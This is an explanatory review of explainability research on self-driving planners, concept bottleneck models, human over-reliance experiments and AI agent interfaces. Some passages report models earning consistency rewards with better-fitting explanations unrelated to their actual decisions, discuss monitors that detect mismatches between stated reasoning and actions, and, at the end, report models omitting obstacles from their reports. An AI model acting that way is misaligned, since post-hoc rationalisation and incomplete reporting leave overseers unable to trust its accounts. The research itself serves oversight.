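Here *c* is the critic's estimate of the probability that a link is consistent, and λ sets how much that link counts. If *c* is 0.9, log *c* is about −0.1, a negligible penalty. If *c* is 0.1, log *c* is about −2.3, so one clear contradiction adds a far larger penalty than several minor doubts.

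On about 20,000 driving scenes from Germany, the resulting model was consistent on all five links 61.4% of the time. A model rewarded for reasoning that resembled an expert's reached 57.5%, and one rewarded only for an accurate path reached 43.4%. The gains of 4% and 18% in the paper's abstract are these differences in percentage points. However, the most consistent model had a slightly larger average path error, 4.32 metres compared with 4.17 for the model trained only on its path.

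The gain came mainly from paths that matched the stated manoeuvre and justification. The model's scene descriptions matched the image in 69% of cases, compared with 77% for the model trained to reason like an expert. Gemini graded these results and had also labelled the critic's training data, so the model may partly have learned to produce outputs that Gemini rates highly. Because the reward goes to any text that fits the path, a model can earn it by writing a better-fitting explanation for a path it would have taken anyway. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that a fully consistent model could still choose its path without using its reasoning.

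They also tested whether consistency helps in emergencies, using AI to add hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. Their model recognised the hazard and planned a suitable response because of it in 7.6% of the scenes (about five), compared with 4.6% (about three) for Alpamayo 1.5. The paper describes this as 1.6 times better, but a difference of about two scenes could easily be chance.

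### Usable reasons or true ones?

Some people argue that users need reasons they can act on, even if those reasons don't describe what happened inside the network. The true account may be a long list of small influences, and a safety driver can't act on the fact that one of them was a tennis racket. Others reply that an unfaithful reason fails when the system makes a mistake, which is when people most need an explanation.

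The best evidence for usable reasons is that short ones help, as "Obstacle ahead" did in the simulator experiment by Koo, Kwac and colleagues. That message named a real obstacle, so the experiment supports leaving out details, but it didn't test replacing the true reason with a false one. To support such a replacement, researchers would have to show that people given a false but more convincing reason supervise the car at least as well as people given a faithful one.

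The opposing argument is that people would soon notice a substituted reason that was usually wrong, so one that stays in use must fit most ordinary situations and fail mainly in unusual ones. For example, "It has detected the cyclist" predicted every stop the Motional car made near cyclists on the test track, but it would have left the safety driver unprepared if the backup system had ever failed to brake.

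Yu and colleagues found that among the 100 reliable explanations, 7 of the 26 paths that didn't match the text were unsafe (27%), compared with 2 of the 74 that matched (3%). They also built automatic monitors that compare the text with the path. The best one, which used lane positions and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, caught 21 of the 26 mismatches and raised four false alarms. A warning from such a monitor could be more useful to a safety driver than the explanation.

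These figures come from nine unsafe paths and cover only text that misdescribes the action. They don't show what happens when the text fits the action but had no part in causing it, and a monitor can't detect that kind of unfaithfulness. A matching explanation also doesn't make a path safe. In a separate set of 15 unsafe paths from hazardous scenes, the text matched the path in five.

Letting an explanation's text control the car makes the explanation faithful, but it also means that an error in the text can kill someone. Nguyen and colleagues placed obstacles on a simulated road and gave Alpamayo 1.5 false text stating that the road was clear. The model had always stopped when it used its own reasoning. With the false text, it still stopped for a car blocking the lane, but it hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. A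 model whose path does not depend on its text avoids this danger, but its explanations are worthless as evidence about its driving.

Engineers can explain a car's decision faithfully without relying on text that steers the car. They can find the cause by removing objects from the scene and replaying the decision, or they can build a planner around concepts that people can read. They can then shorten the explanation by leaving out some details and grouping others. If they can't find an explanation that is both short and true, the screen can still show "Stopping", which tells the safety driver what the car is doing without giving her a false reason.

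## Can an explanation be both simple and faithful?

If a planner made its decisions using concepts that people can read, its explanations could be both short and true, because the concepts on the screen would be the ones that determined the path. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for building systems this way in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She objects to the common practice of training a network that nobody can read and then fitting a second, simpler program to explain it.

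### Interpretable by design

Rudin argues that the second program can't match the network everywhere, because if it did, nobody would need the network. If it agrees with the network 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and the user can't tell which.

An explanation can match most of a program's predictions and still be wrong about how the program makes them. Rudin's example is a program that uses a person's age and criminal record to predict whether the police will arrest them again. Both are correlated with race in the data she has worked with, so an explanation could reproduce most of the predictions with a rule about race, even though the program never used race.

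Rudin would replace such programs with ones that are readable from the start. One of her examples is a list of three rules that predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. A defendant could check these rules against his own record in a minute. On data from a Florida county, the list was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial program that uses more than 130 factors and whose scores US courts consult in bail and parole decisions.

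The usual objection to readable models is that they perform worse. Rudin calls this trade-off a myth, at least for data that already consist of meaningful quantities such as ages and numbers of arrests. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. Her team gained much more from being able to read the results, because this exposed errors in the data. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* argues instead that simple models can't adequately represent many real problems, and cites an argument much like London's for letting doctors use opaque programs that work better.

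Both can be right, because they have different data in mind. A self-driving car works from camera images and laser measurements, and nobody has reduced city driving to a few simple rules. Rudin accepts that interpretability is much harder to define for images, and that readable models can take a lot of computing and expert time to build. She thinks the effort is worthwhile when mistakes have serious consequences.

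*No silver bullet* points out that "interpretable" also has no rigorous definition, and argues that even supposedly interpretable models need explaining. A list of three rules is easy to follow, but a list with 200 conditions may not be.

### Deciding through named concepts

A concept-bottleneck model is a compromise between a rule list and an ordinary network. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes a network with two parts. The first turns the input into scores for concepts that people have chosen, such as "bone spurs" in a knee X-ray. The second grades the arthritis from those scores alone. A radiologist who thinks the bone spur is a flaw in the image can set its score to zero and see whether the grade changes.

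Engineers can train the two parts separately, so that one learns to recognise the concepts and the other learns to decide from their true values. They can also train both jointly, which lets the network adjust its concept scores if that improves the final answer. Koh and colleagues compared these methods with a standard network on two tasks:

| | Arthritis in knee X-rays: typical error, in grades | Birds: wrong species |
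|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Concept bottleneck, trained jointly | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Concept bottleneck, trained separately | 0.435 | 24.0% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the X-rays, where the ten concepts were already used by radiologists for grading. It reduced accuracy somewhat on the birds, though joint training recovered much of the loss. But joint training also lets the network adjust its concept scores, which may change what they mean.

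### How CW-Net chooses a path

The Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net) is the source of the experimental display in the Motional car. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, first described it in a preprint, and *Nature* published the work in September 2026. CW-Net adds a bottleneck to a planner that engineers have already trained. (*Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) covers several other ways of converting a finished network.)

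The planner considers many possible paths, gives each a score and picks the best. Its calculation has these parts:

- *z* is the set of numbers that the network has computed about a possible path and its surroundings. People can't read it.
- *R* is the planner's original last layer, which turns *z* directly into a score, *r* = *R*(*z*).
- *C* is a concept classifier, which turns *z* into a probability for each named concept, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist".
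- *R*′ is a new scoring layer that receives only those probabilities.

CW-Net replaces *R* with *C* and *R*′, so the score of each path becomes *r*′ = *R*′(*C*(*z*)).

Suppose there are only two concepts, and *R*′ multiplies "moving with traffic" by 4 and subtracts 10 times "approaching stopped vehicle". (The numbers are invented, and a real scoring layer can be more complicated.)

| Path | "Approaching stopped vehicle" | "Moving with traffic" | Score | Score with the vehicle concept set to 0 |
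|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 0.9 | 0.9 | −5.4 | 3.6 |
| Stop | 0.2 | 0.1 | −1.6 | 0.4 |

The planner stops because −1.6 is the higher score. If an engineer sets the vehicle concept to zero for both paths, the planner drives on. Changing the concept changes the choice, so the concept is a cause of the stop in the sense the previous section required. Nothing in *z* can affect the score except through the concepts. If *C* only ran beside the original layer *R*, an engineer could change *C*'s output without changing what the car does, as with the driving models that write their reasons separately from their paths.

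According to MIT News, the researchers trained CW-Net on 130 million labelled examples of driving scenes and designed it to mimic the original planner's decisions. Kenny and colleagues report that driving scores with the concepts were within 1% of those without them. This is good evidence that the bottleneck doesn't make this planner much worse on average, but it could still change the planner's behaviour in rare situations.

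The explanations are faithful to the new planner, which contains *R*′. If a company kept the original planner in charge and used CW-Net only to explain it, Rudin's objection would apply wherever the two disagreed.

### Three stops

Kenny and colleagues describe three cases from tests with a real car, including one in which it stopped for parked cars. In that test, the concept classifier ran in parallel with the planner and had no influence on the path. Its label may well have been right, but the case doesn't demonstrate an explanation that is faithful by construction.

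In another, the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone. Tomov reports that the safety driver blamed the cone, but the car still stopped after the researchers removed it. CW-Net's display read "approaching stopped vehicle", although there was no such vehicle. Tomov attributes the error to the planner's training data. CW-Net's explanation helped the team predict the stops and eventually fix them.

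Removing the cone proved the driver wrong, but the display could still have been wrong too, because the car could have been reacting to something else nearby. The direct test would be to set the vehicle concept to zero and see whether the planner's output changed to driving on.

In the third case, the safety driver wrongly thought the planner had taken the cyclist on the test track into account. The display showed a low value for "close to cyclist". The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* adds that the car's perception software had detected the cyclist, but the engineers had not set up the experimental planner to receive data about cyclists. *z* therefore contained little or nothing from which *C* could recognise a cyclist, and the value would probably have stayed low however close the cyclist came. The low reading was useful because it made the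 driver more cautious, but she could have learned the same thing before the drive from a single sentence stating that the planner did not take account of cyclists.

### Does a concept mean what its label says?

In the preprint, the concepts had a recall of 77% and a precision of 23%. Recall is the share of real occurrences that the classifier detects, and precision is the share of its detections that are real. If a concept with exactly these figures were present in 100 scenes, the classifier would detect it in 77 of them. It would also report the concept in about 258 scenes where it was absent, since the 77 correct detections would be 23% of about 335 in total.

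How bad this is depends on how rare the concept is. If those 100 scenes came from a set of 10,000, the classifier would raise a false alarm in only 2.6% of the other 9,900. It would be good at telling scenes apart, but most of its reports would still be wrong because the concept is rare. If 1,000 of the 10,000 scenes contained the concept, the same precision and recall would mean a false alarm in 29% of the rest.

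The safety driver has to deal with the false alarms either way. If "approaching stopped vehicle" lights up and she sees an empty road, she can't be sure why. The planner may be treating the road as if a vehicle were there, in which case the display is faithful and has exposed a dangerous error. Or the unit may respond to a wider category, such as anything that usually makes cars slow down, and the label is too narrow. The car might then stop in places where she would never expect it to "detect" a vehicle.

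Koh and colleagues warned that when concept accuracy is low, a model's concepts need not match the real ones, and they would not expect changing the model's concepts to give meaningful results. Setting the unit to zero would still show that it caused the stop, but to learn what the unit represents, engineers would have to collect its false alarms and find what they have in common.

A display could reduce the false alarms by showing a concept only when its probability is very high, but it would then miss more real occurrences. It would also hide some of the weaker signals that still affect the path.

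### Can hidden information pass through the concepts?

A probability can carry more information than its label suggests. Suppose the car assigns "approaching stopped vehicle" a probability of 0.81 on a dry road and 0.87 on a wet one. The driver would read both as "probably a stopped vehicle", but *R*′ could learn to brake earlier at 0.87. The wet road would then affect the car's behaviour without appearing on the screen, which researchers call leakage.

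Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found a way to detect when a model uses information that its concepts don't contain. They trained models to grade knee X-rays through a single concept, and compared them with models trained on the true value of that concept. A model that used only the concept should not do better than one given its true value. Yet across the ten concepts, the jointly trained models had an average error of 0.47 grades, compared with 0.69 for the models given the true values. The extra accuracy had to come from information outside the concept. Models with separately trained parts had an average error of 0.68, so they showed little sign of the problem.

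Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, give a formal definition. Let *c* be the true value of a concept, *ĉ* the model's output for it and *y* the correct answer to the task. The concept leaks information about the task if

*I*(*ĉ*; *y*) > *I*(*c*; *y*)

where *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In an artificial example, a model had to answer "yes" if either of two concepts was present. When the training put little weight on getting the concepts right, the output for the first concept came to resemble the final answer more than the concept itself.

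Parisini and colleagues identify an incomplete list of concepts as one of the main causes of leakage. If the road surface matters but isn't on the list, a network does better in training by storing information about it inside another concept. Any list short enough for a driver to read will leave out things that matter for driving.

CW-Net's results give a reason to check for leakage. If *R*′ treated every report of a stopped vehicle alike, and most of those reports were false, the car would keep braking unnecessarily. Since it drives about as well as before, *R*′ must be distinguishing between the reports. It may do so legitimately, by giving less weight to a probability of 0.55 than to one of 0.95 or by combining several concepts, but it may also be using hidden information. The driving scores can't show which explanation is right, and *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation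 Models the Answer?* (2025) notes that leakage is hard to detect because it doesn't make a model perform worse.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a test that engineers could adapt for a planner. The researchers shuffled the concept labels among the training images, so that "has wings" might go with a picture of a truck, and retrained the models. A model that relies on the meaning of its concepts should then do no better than chance, which is 10% with ten kinds of image. Their own model passed, but an older design scored well above chance. If CW-Net still drove well after training on shuffled labels, the meanings of its concepts would have little effect on its driving.

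Engineers could prevent leakage by rounding every concept to yes or no before it reached *R*′ and training the two parts separately. This could hurt performance for a planner with many false alarms, because rounding would remove the difference between low confidence and near certainty from the input to *R*′.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that researchers worry too much about leakage, in which a model uses information beyond its listed concepts. According to the paper, real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, so a model limited to them will be inaccurate and still unable to explain its answers fully. Espinosa Zarlenga would accept leakage as long as the model also responds properly when an expert corrects its concepts, and he proposes training models to give the right answer when all their concepts have their true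 values.

This is a reasonable standard for a radiologist, who can correct the concepts and has time to do so, but a safety driver can only read them. If her screen shows the same values on two days and the car stops on only one, it doesn't help her that the planner would have responded well to corrections. For her, leakage has the same effect as an explanation that leaves out an important cause.

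### Did people predict the car better?

Kenny and colleagues also ran an online survey of 120 people. Average agreement with a wrong belief about the car's behaviour was 3.37 with CW-Net's explanations, compared with 5.46 without them. The difference is large, but agreeing less with a wrong belief isn't the same as being able to predict what the car will do. Someone who reads "approaching stopped vehicle" will be less inclined to blame the cone, simply because they have read another explanation. To test someone's mental model, researchers would have to show them the same spot without the cone and ask whether the car will stop.

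The researchers dropped a fourth item from the survey. Its explanation swayed people even though it was wrong. The ratings therefore measure how persuasive the explanations were, and the benefit depended on the researchers choosing cases where CW-Net was right.

The version in *Nature* has better evidence. According to The Rundown, one online study tested whether nine Motional experts and 30 other people could anticipate the car's behaviour, and another tested this with 99 participants, comparing CW-Net's concepts with information about speed and steering. The researchers found that predictions improved in both studies, including during surprising events in the larger one.

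However, a person was driving the car in the larger study's public-road recordings, so the concepts on the screen can't have caused its movements. They may have helped by drawing attention to relevant things in the traffic, which a good display of detected objects might also do. To show that faithfulness itself matters, an experiment would have to compare CW-Net's concepts with equally clear labels that had no influence on the path, and include cases where the two disagreed.

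Participants in an online study can also give the screen their full attention. The Rundown reports that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities. It also reports that the researchers describe CW-Net as a proof of concept, tested in a limited number of scenarios with one type of planner.

### What the planner's reasons leave out

Tomov writes, "If the car brakes, it's because a given concept triggered it." The cyclist case in the same article is a counterexample, because the backup system stopped the car. CW-Net's display could show that the planner had not accounted for the cyclist, but not why the car stopped.

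In the road tests, another program, Lab2Car, converted the planner's path before the car followed it. *Lab2Car* (Heim, Suárez-Ruiz and colleagues, 2024) describes how the program turns a rough path from an experimental planner into one that is safe, comfortable and physically possible for the car. CW-Net explains why the planner preferred the rough path. If Lab2Car then made the car slow down earlier or leave more room, the reason would not be among CW-Net's concepts.

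A safety driver who sees the car stop could therefore be looking at any of these situations:

| Why the car stopped | What the concept display can show |
|---|---|
| The planner responded to a real stopped vehicle | "Approaching stopped vehicle" |
| The planner responded to a vehicle that wasn't there | "Approaching stopped vehicle" |
| Lab2Car changed the planner's path | The reasons for the original path |
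| The backup system braked | The reasons for a path the car didn't follow |

She can distinguish the first two by looking at the road. For the others, she needs to know which part of the car was in control. The car's software could record this reliably, because a backup system has to send a command to brake. "Emergency brake active" would be a simple and faithful explanation of the stop near the cyclist, without requiring anyone to interpret a neural network. The planner's concepts could then appear below it, clearly labeled as explaining only the path the planner had proposed.

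## When do explanations make people trust too much?

An explanation can be short and faithful and still make people worse at noticing mistakes. Operators who see more of a program's reasoning tend to accept more of its good advice without rejecting more of the bad. Experiments in which ordinary people take on-screen advice from AI suggest several reasons. People may treat the mere presence of an explanation as evidence that the system is competent. The details may distract them from something odd in the case itself. Or they may decide that checking the explanation isn't worth the effort.

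### A sign of competence

Many early studies found that people made better decisions when an AI system explained its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed a weakness in this evidence. In the studies they examined, the AI alone did better than people did with its help, so people could have raised their scores simply by following its advice more often.

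Bansal and colleagues therefore chose problems on which the AI was about as accurate as a person. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from the US law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted influential words or phrases, and for logic questions it was a short argument.

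On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw a standard explanation. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on any task. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

The logic questions show how persuasive an explanation of a wrong answer can be. The researchers took arguments for the correct answers from a test-preparation book. It had none for the wrong answers, so one of the researchers wrote those in the same style. When the AI chose wrongly, participants read a well-written argument for its mistake. None of the explanations came from the AI, so they were plausible but not faithful.

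Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) suggest in *To Trust or to Think* that people seldom evaluate each explanation and instead form a general impression of how competent the AI is. Longer explanations may make the AI seem more competent. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes research in which longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

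*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) found much the same pattern in an experiment that asked 240 people whether the prices of used cars were reasonable. A language model analysed each car's photographs and specifications and gave advice that was right 75% of the time. Some people saw only its overall verdict. Others also saw two separate verdicts, one based on the photographs and one on the specifications, or written explanations, or both.

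| What people saw | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 68% | 44% | 62% |
| With separate verdicts | 72% | 36% | 63% |
| With an explanation | 72% | 40% | 64% |
| With both | 77% | 35% | 67% |

People made more correct decisions with both additions, but mainly because they agreed with the AI more often. Their sensitivity (d′) barely rose, from about 0.31 to 0.38. Every group scored below the 75% it would have reached by accepting all the advice. The separate verdicts reliably made people reject wrong advice less often, while the explanations had no reliable effect on this.

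The separate verdicts changed people's decisions only when the two agreed. Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the AI was right equally often whether the verdicts agreed or not, so agreement was no evidence of a correct answer. In many real systems agreement would be some evidence, and the participants had no way to know how reliable a sign it was in the study. A screen showing "camera and laser scanner agree" could reassure a safety driver in the same way, even if steam had caused errors in both.

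### Details that hide the mistake

Even a completely faithful explanation can cause trouble. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a simple formula. The shortest version of the formula started with a fixed amount and added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Some people could see the formula, while others saw only its predictions, which were the same for everyone on nearly all the apartments.

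The formula ignores whether an apartment has a sensible number of bathrooms for its bedrooms, so the researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The bathrooms alone added $1.05 million to the prediction. In the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, people who could see the formula stayed closer to the inflated price than people who couldn't, even though they had everything they needed to spot the problem. The same thing happened in a second experiment with 750 people and prices more typical of the United States.

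People who saw the short formula were still the best at guessing its predictions. The explanation improved their mental model but did not make them better at catching mistakes. Similarly, a safety driver could learn to predict every turn her car makes and still fail to notice that one is dangerous.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers had distracted people from the strange layout. In their fourth experiment, with 800 people, half the participants saw a message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The message improved their estimates, and seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference. This is consistent with distraction, although the message may also have made people suspect that the prediction was wrong.

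### When checking isn't worth the effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that over-reliance is often a choice, in which people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. The researchers tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to pick the true exit of a maze from four options. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was usually right about 80% of the time. Its explanation was a route drawn on the maze. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

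The drawn route reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, which measured 50 squares by 50, but not in small or medium ones. Solving a maze of that size is laborious, and following a line is much easier. When the researchers wrote the route as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), people accepted wrong suggestions about as often as they did with no explanation. In another version, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall. Only 15 people saw that version, and none of them accepted a wrong suggestion.

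Payment mattered too. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions when each correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent. The argument can be put as a rough rule. Checking is worthwhile if

*p* × *d* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the chance that the advice is wrong, *d* the chance that a check would reveal and correct the mistake, *L* the loss from accepting it, and *C* the cost of the check. Suppose the advice is wrong one time in four and a check always works. Each check is then worth 12.5 cents at the high bonus and a quarter of a cent at the low one. At the participants' basic pay of about 20 cents a minute, the high bonus justifies about 37 seconds of checking and the low one less than a second.

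This rule helps to explain the automation conundrum. If mistakes become a thousand times rarer, each check is worth a thousandth as much to the person making it, unless each mistake also causes a greater loss. A self-driving car's mistake could kill someone, but the safety driver may never have seen such a mistake, and other people would suffer most of the harm.

The rule also favours explanations that people can quickly check against the world. "Stopped vehicle ahead" is like the drawn route, because the safety driver can look at the road and see whether a vehicle is there. A concept score of 0.81 is more like the list of directions, which is harder to check.

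### Why trust ratings mislead

Many studies of displays can't detect over-reliance because they measure trust with questionnaires. For example, Wang and colleagues had 30 drivers rate an in-car robot after it announced a phone call and after it told a joke. Such ratings may show whether drivers are comfortable with the robot, but neither task gave them wrong advice to reject.

A higher trust rating is an improvement only if the system deserves the trust, and people's ratings can differ from their behaviour. In the first apartment experiment, people rated their confidence in the short, visible formula about a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale than in a longer, hidden one, but they followed both equally closely. Buçinca and colleagues found that people who trusted the AI more tended to do worse when it was wrong.

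*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies that measured what people did with AI advice. In many of the newer ones, people decide alone, see the advice, and can then change their answer. "Relative AI reliance" is how often people who start out wrong switch to the AI's answer when the advice is right. "Relative self-reliance" is how often people who start out right keep their answer when the advice is wrong. Both measures leave out cases where the person and the AI already agreed, since agreement doesn't show that the person relied on the AI.

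However, making people decide before they see the advice can change how they treat it. When Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did this in their third experiment, seeing the formula no longer made people worse at correcting its mistakes. Twenty of the 22 studies in the review used a similar procedure, so they may underestimate over-reliance on displays that show advice immediately.

A sound study reports separately how often people accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice. It also compares how well the person and the system do together with how well each does alone, because adding a person can make performance worse. Mishra and colleagues cite an analysis of 106 experiments, which found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two did alone.

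If the system acts instead of advising, researchers should also pause the task and ask participants what it will do next. They still need the test with wrong decisions, because the people who best predicted the apartment formula's output were among those who corrected it least.

### Making people decide first

Buçinca and colleagues tested ways of making people think before they accept advice. Their 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In the ordinary designs, its suggestion and explanation appeared immediately. In the others, people had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing the suggestion.

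When the AI was wrong about the ingredient, people followed it 64% of the time with the ordinary designs and found the right ingredient 8% of the time. With the other designs, they followed it 48% of the time and found the right ingredient 27% of the time. People who had no AI found it 49% of the time on the same questions, so even the better designs left people worse off when the AI was wrong. Across all the questions, accuracy was almost the same, at 56% with the ordinary designs and 57% with the others.

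People rated the designs that made them think as more complex, and one of these designs added half a minute to every decision. When the AI was wrong, people tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a company that chose a display by customer ratings might reject the safer one. On the full task of choosing both ingredients, the designs that made people think significantly improved results when the AI was wrong only for people who enjoy demanding thinking. The three designs didn't differ reliably from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than waiting.

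### Warning people about their own reliance

In *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, Okamura and Yamada (2020) tested warnings based on how people behave. Participants flew a simulated drone along a road and chose at each checkpoint whether to look for potholes themselves or leave it to the drone. The drone's inspections were right 90% of the time in good weather and 50% after a thunderstorm began. A gauge on the screen showed the drone's reliability throughout.

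With only the gauge, people inspected 15% of the checkpoints themselves before the storm and 22% during it, which was not a reliable change. Another group saw the message "This choice might not be a good idea" when they kept choosing automatic inspection during the storm. This group then inspected 63% of the later checkpoints themselves. A red warning triangle, a falling tone and a cartoon drone had weaker effects than the message.

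The written warning also improved people's sensitivity during the storm, from 0.38 to 0.92. Accuracy was 72% with the warning and 60% without one, but did not differ significantly between the groups. The results come from only 116 of the 194 participants, because the rest flew the drone off course and didn't finish in time.

The main drawback is extra work, because Okamura and Yamada expected a manual inspection to take about 15 seconds and an automatic one about 10. The warning also depends on knowing when the person would do better than the machine. The researchers determined this in the experiment by controlling the weather. A real system would have to estimate it, and would give no warning about a fault it couldn't detect.

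The warning to take more time and check the display did not make students using the Recommender more accurate. Performance on the drone task may have been easier to improve, because the drone's inspections had become little better than guesses and people only had to stop using them.

### Alternatives, confidence and training

Bansal and colleagues also tried showing the case against the AI's answer. Some participants saw explanations for the two most likely answers, either every time or only when the AI's confidence was low. Showing both only at low confidence made people agree with the AI less often in those cases, but accuracy didn't improve significantly. People may have become suspicious without knowing the right answer. They also had more to read, and fewer of them found the explanations useful when they saw both every time.

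Raees and Papangelis list second opinions among the remedies that helped. Mishra and colleagues cite a study in which a disagreeing second opinion made people rely less on the first AI, whether or not the first AI was right. A second opinion is therefore most useful when the person has time to find out which one is correct.

The evidence on confidence ratings is mixed. *Engaging with AI* (2025) reports that showing the AI's confidence significantly improved people's reliance, while text and visual explanations did not. But the Recommender's ratings didn't help students, and Raees and Papangelis include displays of uncertainty among the methods that had no effect.

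*Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes adding supporting explanations only when a person's trust is low, on the theory that a sceptical person will examine them more critically. This would avoid giving persuasive arguments to people who already trust the system too much, but the system would need a good way to measure trust.

Training people with examples of an AI's failures is sensible, but the evidence for it is mostly indirect. Bansal and colleagues told participants after every review whether they had been right. On the book reviews, most of the AI's mistakes were easy to recognise, and when the AI was wrong, explaining its answer improved participants' accuracy by about 5%. The researchers suspect that people learned from these obvious mistakes to rely on the AI less. They didn't test this, and the book task also differed from the other tasks in ways unrelated to how obvious the mistakes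 were.

Such training takes time and could make people too wary. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues put their strange apartments last because people tend to lose trust in a model after seeing it make a mistake. Training should therefore show both when the system works and when it fails, so people learn to tell the situations apart.

### From a screen to a moving machine

A safety driver accepts a self-driving car's decision by doing nothing, whereas someone judging an AI's advice has to press a button to accept it. This difference probably makes safety drivers more likely to over-rely on the car, as does the rarity of serious mistakes. High stakes should encourage checking, but the crash in Tempe shows that they don't guarantee it.

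Expertise could, by contrast, make people less likely to trust too much. Twenty of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices. An experienced safety driver has her own view of the road and may have seen the car fail, so an explanation may do less to convince her that the car is competent. The percentages from price and maze experiments are therefore a poor guide to how often operators will miss mistakes.

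Distraction is probably the problem that applies most directly to autonomous systems. People overlooked the apartment's layout even though it was on the same screen as the formula, and a driver has to look away from the road to read about the car's reasoning. Similarly, professional nuclear plant operators checked the plant's data less when they had extra screens.

The drone experiment comes closest to supervising a moving machine, but a message prompted participants to choose at each checkpoint, and a wrong choice hurt nobody. Okamura and Yamada suggest that a car could monitor reliance continuously, for instance with a touch sensor on the steering wheel, but a driver can hold the wheel without watching the road.

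Which remedies are practical depends on how much time the person has. A 30-second wait is useless to a safety driver with two seconds to react, but a ship's navigator with ten minutes could choose a manoeuvre before seeing the system's proposal. The safety driver could practise before her shift by watching recordings, predicting what the car will do and saying whether she would intervene. During the drive, she could get a short warning that heavy rain has made the sensors unreliable.

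## What do users of software agents need to see?

Unlike a safety driver, who watches a car she could stop at any moment, someone who gives work to a software agent usually wants to do something else while it runs. The agent may spend hours browsing, writing code, sending messages or buying things before the user comes back to a finished job. The user is still its operator, because she approves some of its actions and can stop it. But nearly everything she knows about the job comes from what the interface shows her, often after the agent has acted.

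### Before, during and after a job

OpenAI's dots are a current example. They are always-on assistants inside ChatGPT, each with its own computer in the cloud. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes one that detects a $300 price cut on a television its user bought a few weeks earlier, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves.

OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* says that users of a dot, its always-on AI agent, choose before a job what the dot can do on its own. In *OpenAI's Dots*, Voorhees (2026) writes that his dot started with access only to its own computer and, over the first days, asked for more as his tasks required it. He found these requests well paced. *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that subscribers in the United States can approve a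 dot's purchases through a wallet in ChatGPT.

During and after a job, users can look at a list called Recent Activity, pause the dot or read its messages. When Voorhees tried it, all the messages were in one long conversation that ChatGPT's search didn't cover, so he had to scroll back to find earlier results. That is a poor design for users who want to know what the agent did on an earlier day.

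Other companies' agents give more detail when they ask for approval. xAI's *Use Grok Bot* describes a card that shows the proposed operation and its inputs. It also suggests telling the agent to show the current value, the proposed value and the expected impact before it changes an advertising budget. The user can then compare the current and proposed budgets, which a prompt that said only "Update budget?" would not allow.

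Some agents also have a live view. ChatGPT agent, an earlier OpenAI product, let users switch between two views, one showing the model's reasoning and actions and the other showing the windows it was using, according to AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*. A live view helps only if the user can still intervene. According to Mistral's *Safety and approvals*, the stop button may not interrupt an action in progress, and users should treat anything that has reached an outside system as done. For an email or a payment, the approval request is therefore the user's last dependable chance to catch a mistake.

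### A missing bank statement

In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than the previous model. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI added instructions to its coding agent, Codex, that substantially reduce these omissions.

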